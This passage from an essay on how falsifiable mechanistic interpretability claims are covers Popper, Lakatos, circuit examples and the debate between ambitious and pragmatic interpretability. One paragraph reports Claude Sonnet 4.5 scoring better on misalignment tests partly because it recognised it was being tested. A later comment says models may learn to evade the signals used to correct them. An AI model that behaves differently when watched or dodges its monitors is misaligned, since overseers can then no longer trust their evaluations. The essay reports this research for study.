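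Goodfire released its code, so others can repeat the decomposition or test the published one. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the published parts to retrain the same 67-million-parameter model, partly to check whether they reflect real structure. Training improved immediately when the author adjusted only the one part whose description was exclusively about German. This result gives the descriptions some support from outside the original experiments, but it is a single informal case. Because the project reused Goodfire's decomposition, it also doesn't test whether another team starting from the same model would find the same parts.

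## How an account can escape outside evidence

The eight cases so far range from an account of one prompt to claims about every network.

| Case | What it claims to cover | What would contradict it | Who can test it | What it leaves over | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object circuit | One behaviour of GPT-2 small, attention heads only | The circuit and the model behaving differently | Anyone | Part of the right name's lead, and all the MLPs | Failed strict tests, but later work confirmed some of its heads |
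| Attribution graphs | One output on one prompt | A changed feature having the wrong effect | Only Anthropic, for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Error terms and attention patterns | Many predicted effects appeared, but most prompts gave no satisfying insight |
| XOR network | How a tiny network computes XOR | Inconsistent labels or a failed swap | Anyone who trains a similar network | Neurons outside the chosen circuit | Thousands of explanations passed |
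| Decision trees, kernel formulas, unrestricted alignment maps | Any network of a very general kind | Nothing about what the network learned | Anyone | Nothing | They fit untrained networks too |
| Bracket checker and maximum finder | Everything that matters to one task | Harmless swaps doing damage (a weak guarantee is ambiguous) | Anyone who trains a similar network | Lost performance, or accuracy the proof can't guarantee | Early versions failed, and fuller accounts scored lower |
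| Addition and group networks | The whole algorithm | Neurons not doing the named operation | Anyone | Small residues in the weights | Later teams found gaps and a wrong operation |
| AlgZoo networks | A network's accuracy, deduced from its weights | An estimate less accurate than sampling | Anyone | Surprise and estimation error | Worked for 10 weights, roughly for 32, not for 432 |
| Decomposition of a language model's weights | The weights outside the embeddings | Removing unneeded parts changing the output | Anyone, with Goodfire's code | Correction terms and lost performance | A long enough search broke it |

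Researchers have refuted some of the broadest claims here in detail, such as those about the arithmetic networks, but others, such as the claim that every network is a decision tree, can't be refuted.

### Broad claims and precise claims

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a claim becomes more testable as it becomes more universal or more precise, because it then rules out more. For example, "All heavenly bodies move in ellipses" is more universal than "All planets move in ellipses" because it also covers comets. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" is just as universal but more precise, since a circle is a special kind of ellipse. This last claim is false, but it is the most testable of the three, because a single body on a stretched orbit would contradict it.

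The same two changes make a claim about a circuit more testable. Hadad and colleagues, who used verification software to certify circuits, write the claim that a circuit agrees with its network as

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z,$$

where $f_G(z)$ is the network's output on input $z$, $f_C(z)$ is the output with everything outside the circuit held fixed, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. Enlarging the set of inputs $Z$ makes the claim more universal, and reducing $\delta$ makes it more precise. Hadad and colleagues report that circuits chosen by checking sampled inputs could stop matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to those inputs. A claim about the sampled inputs alone would have survived.

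For a complete explanation, $Z$ contains every input of the stated kind, so by Popper's measure the explanation should be among the easiest to refute. Breadth therefore doesn't make an explanation unfalsifiable, although an explanation can be broad because it is imprecise, as the decision-tree claim is.

Popper compared claims by what they rule out, but two claims that rule out the same amount can carry very different risks of being wrong. A printout of a network's weights rules out as much as any explanation could, but it can be wrong only if a weight is misprinted.

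### Where the protection comes from

Researchers can protect an explanation from outside evidence by allowing any mapping between it and the network, including non-linear maps of the kind that aligned an algorithm with untrained language models. They can assign whatever the explanation misses to a remainder, as attribution graphs do with the error terms that make them match the model exactly. They can wait until after the result to decide what counts as passing, as Goodfire did when it searched for damaging removals without first saying how much damage would be too much. They can test an explanation on what they fitted it to, as Redwood Research did when it revised its account of the bracket network while watching the score. A company can also keep a model's weights private, as Anthropic does with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

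Some of these problems are more serious than others. If the mapping is free enough, or a remainder makes up any difference, the account can't fail the test. If the pass mark is set late or the test set is reused, the account can still fail, but a pass is much less informative. Closed access doesn't weaken the claim, which could still be false, but only the company can show that it is.

Someone defending a partial explanation, such as an attribution graph, can use any of these protections. Someone defending a complete explanation is probably more tempted to adjust the mapping, the remainder or the pass mark, because they can't reply that a failed input was out of scope.

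Lee and colleagues say that for engineers to rely on a claim when debugging a model, it would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. A stable unit prevents the claim's author from pointing to a different part of the network each time. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature for refusing requests, which researchers found using chat-formatted text but which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. One could reply that the model uses another feature for refusal there. This may be true, but then the original claim is no longer about refusal in general.

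*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for people other than an account's authors to check for such problems. Its suggested guidelines include running controls on random networks, testing on held-out and altered inputs, and reporting failures as well as successes. It notes that both of the conflicting accounts of group multiplication had passed peer review. It also proposes a public platform for replications and negative results too small to publish as papers. It warns that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

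### Blaming another assumption

Even a well-stated claim can survive a failed test, because every experiment tests it together with other assumptions. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that we can keep any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

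An ablation experiment, for example, relies on a claim $H$ about a component and on auxiliary assumptions $A_1,\dots,A_n$. These might include that the replacement value is neutral, that the rest of the network carries on as before, and that the code has no bugs. Together they predict a result $O$:

$$(H\land A_1\land\cdots\land A_n)\Rightarrow O.$$

If $O$ doesn't happen, at least one of these is false, but logic doesn't tell us which.

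An auxiliary assumption can also make a wrong claim look right. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, but permanently damaging it disrupted singing only for a while. The silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor measure of what the region itself did. In language models, the error is often the opposite, because backup heads can make an ablated head look less important than it is.

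Researchers can often test the assumption they want to blame. Hu and colleagues give an example from the motor cortex of mice, where neurons on both sides of the brain are active before a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered. One explanation was that the other side restored it. As that explanation predicts, when the experimenters silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse was due to move.

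The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this difference to judge repairs to a theory. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he called a change progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates the failure. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed an unseen planet. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. He later tried the same repair for Mercury, with a planet called Vulcan. That proposal could also be tested, but nobody found the planet.

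### One account, repaired three times

Suppose a small language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are" 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The choice depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, and someone claims that the model gets this information only from attention head 5. If so, turning off head 5 should reduce accuracy to about 50% on every kind of sentence, but accuracy falls only to 93%.

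The author keeps the claim about head 5 and proposes that head 9 takes over when head 5 is off. This predicts two results that nobody has looked for. Turning off head 9 alone should change very little, and turning off both heads should reduce accuracy to 50%. Accuracy is still 98% with only head 9 off, and it falls to 51% with both off on sentences like "The keys are", where the verb comes directly after the subject. So far the repair is progressive, because it has correctly predicted new results. But with both heads off, accuracy is still 88% on sentences like "The keys on the table are", where other words separate the subject from the verb.

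The author now says that the account covers only sentences in which the verb comes directly after the subject. This change yields no new predictions, so Lakatos would call it degenerating. The narrower claim is still testable and may be true. An author who is open about the change has replaced a complete account of how the model chooses between "is" and "are" with a partial one.

A second researcher tests irregular plurals, such as "The geese are", which fall within the new limits. With both heads off, accuracy is 80%. The author replies that other parts of the model can take over too, and that how much they do so depends on the sentence. The second repair narrowed the account, but this third one removes its remaining content, because any accuracy from 50% to 98% now fits, whichever sentences anyone tests.

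The third repair could still be right. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of compensation varies from input to input. But the repair needs to specify which parts take over, on which sentences and by how much. If the author named head 3 as the backup for irregular plurals, someone could turn off heads 3, 5 and 9 together and see whether accuracy fell to 50%.

A good record of the account's history would make this retreat easy to see. Lan and colleagues propose recording the assumptions, experiments and other claims that each claim depends on. Readers could then see that the author had changed the assumption about backups twice and the scope once, and that only the first change had led to a successful new prediction.

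Hu and colleagues suggest that when individual components turn out to be unstable, researchers should look for a more abstract pattern that persists. There is evidence for such patterns in some language models, where a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the components that carried it out changed. But this kind of revision needs particular care. A more abstract description usually rules out less, so moving to one after a failure can also be a way of avoiding the next failure. McCracken and colleagues made such a revision for modular addition, and their looser account at least predicted how the number of frequencies should grow.

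### Frameworks that nobody can refute

Science also depends on ideas that no experiment could refute. One such idea in interpretability is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that interpretability is intractable unless it is true. No failure to understand a network would refute it, because someone might succeed later. Likewise, failing to find a good mechanistic estimate would not refute ARC's conjecture that one always exists.

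Popper recognised that claims of this form, that something exists somewhere, are unfalsifiable, but he didn't think they were worthless. One of his examples was ancient atomism, an untestable idea that eventually developed into testable theories. Causal abstraction may be developing in a similar way in interpretability. It rules out very little when the maps are unrestricted, but researchers working within it have proposed particular algorithms and simple maps that could fail, and some of these have failed.

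Other philosophers rejected falsifiability as the mark of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within a framework they don't question. People usually blame a failure on the scientist, and only an accumulation of serious failures threatens the framework. Larry Laudan objected in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983) that Popper's criterion classifies too many claims as scientific. The claim that the Earth is flat is testable, but few people would call it science.

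*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends choosing between ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Someone could reasonably keep a framework on these grounds even if no evidence could refute it.

These are good arguments against using falsifiability to decide what counts as science or what to fund. A framework can deserve credit for the discoveries people make with it, but those discoveries still need evidence from tests that could have shown them to be wrong.

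### Complete understanding or useful results

Researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are worth pursuing. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the overall impression can be misleading. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which quickly exposes several wrong assumptions. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. ARC has a narrower purpose, estimating the risk of failures too rare to appear in testing.

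Neel Nanda, first author on the 2023 work on modular addition, and his team at Google DeepMind have stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a practical problem, finding a measurable task that tracks progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team still considers complete understanding a reasonable bet for some researchers, but wants to judge that work too by its results on tasks rather than by how closely an explanation approximates a network.

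*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, without a detailed account of how the model recognises tests.

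The DeepMind team was disappointed with complete explanations partly because its evidence was hard to interpret. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced their approximation error, but it was unclear how a smaller, nonzero error related to their usefulness. The team learned more from testing its prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which mostly failed. Because of this and other poor results, the team made autoencoders a lower priority, although it still finds them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

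Success on a practical task is strong evidence that a method works, but weaker evidence about why. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet's activations could have changed its behaviour through some side effect, and the Google DeepMind team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. The team answers that a task can also test a prediction drawn from an explanation. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The team and Gao disagree less here, since both want explanations to face tests they might fail.

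One comment on Gao's post suggests that practical methods may work only for a limited time, because using a signal to correct a model also rewards the model for evading that signal. Full understanding might be harder to evade. Another comment says that if "full understanding" comes to mean only answers more reliable than those from practical methods, it is unclear why the work should be called ambitious. Redefining the term this way weakens the claim to keep it defensible, as the repairs to the invented account did. Gao's safeguard is to keep replacing tests with stricter ones. He admits that researchers have little incentive to do this, because a stricter test can make a better explanation look no more impressive than an earlier one.

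A mathematician commenting on the post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks whether every small set of inputs might have a mechanistic explanation even though no single explanation covers them all. If so, successful partial explanations would never add up to a complete one. Goodfire's plan to combine explanations of single inputs assumes that they do add up, at least approximately.

### How hard circuits are to find

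Anyone looking for a circuit, for either purpose, may also run into a limit on computation. Hadad and colleagues illustrate what makes the search difficult with a toy network of six components. They compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and a constant 0, where ⊕ means XOR and both inputs are 0 or 1. The network combines all six with XOR. Everything cancels except $x_2$, so the output is always $x_2$. Several circuits also compute $x_2$, and they are minimal in different senses:

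| Sense of "minimal" | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | The first five components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $x_2,\ x_1,\ x_1$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $x_1,\ x_1\oplus x_2$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $x_2$ |

The locally minimal circuit contains two copies of $x_1$ that cancel out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working. Someone who removed only one component at a time would wrongly conclude that the circuit needs all three.

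Claims of minimality that rule out more can take more work to establish. For a model with 144 attention heads, like GPT-2 small, a search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with around eight checks, but finding a locally minimal one may take thousands. Trying every possible set of heads to find the smallest circuit would take about $2\times10^{43}$ checks.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many questions of this kind are intractable even for simple MLPs. If a standard conjecture in computer science is right, no algorithm can answer them efficiently in every case, even one that avoids trying every set. The paper also shows that some more modest questions are tractable, including the search for quasi-minimal circuits. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij,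 2023) proves that one circuit-finding task remains hard even without many of the usual practical obstacles, and that no efficient method can reliably approximate the answer.

These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. For example, He and colleagues established the exact size of some small circuits in language models by checking every smaller set. Even in the worst case, someone could still propose a complete explanation after a lucky guess or years of study, and one counterexample would refute it.

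Finding that counterexample can also be hard. A short search did only limited damage to Goodfire's decomposition, but a longer one broke it. A false explanation of a large network might therefore go unrefuted for years because nobody can search well enough, even if it has none of the protections described above. The more thoroughly people have searched for counterexamples, the more an explanation's survival counts in its favour.
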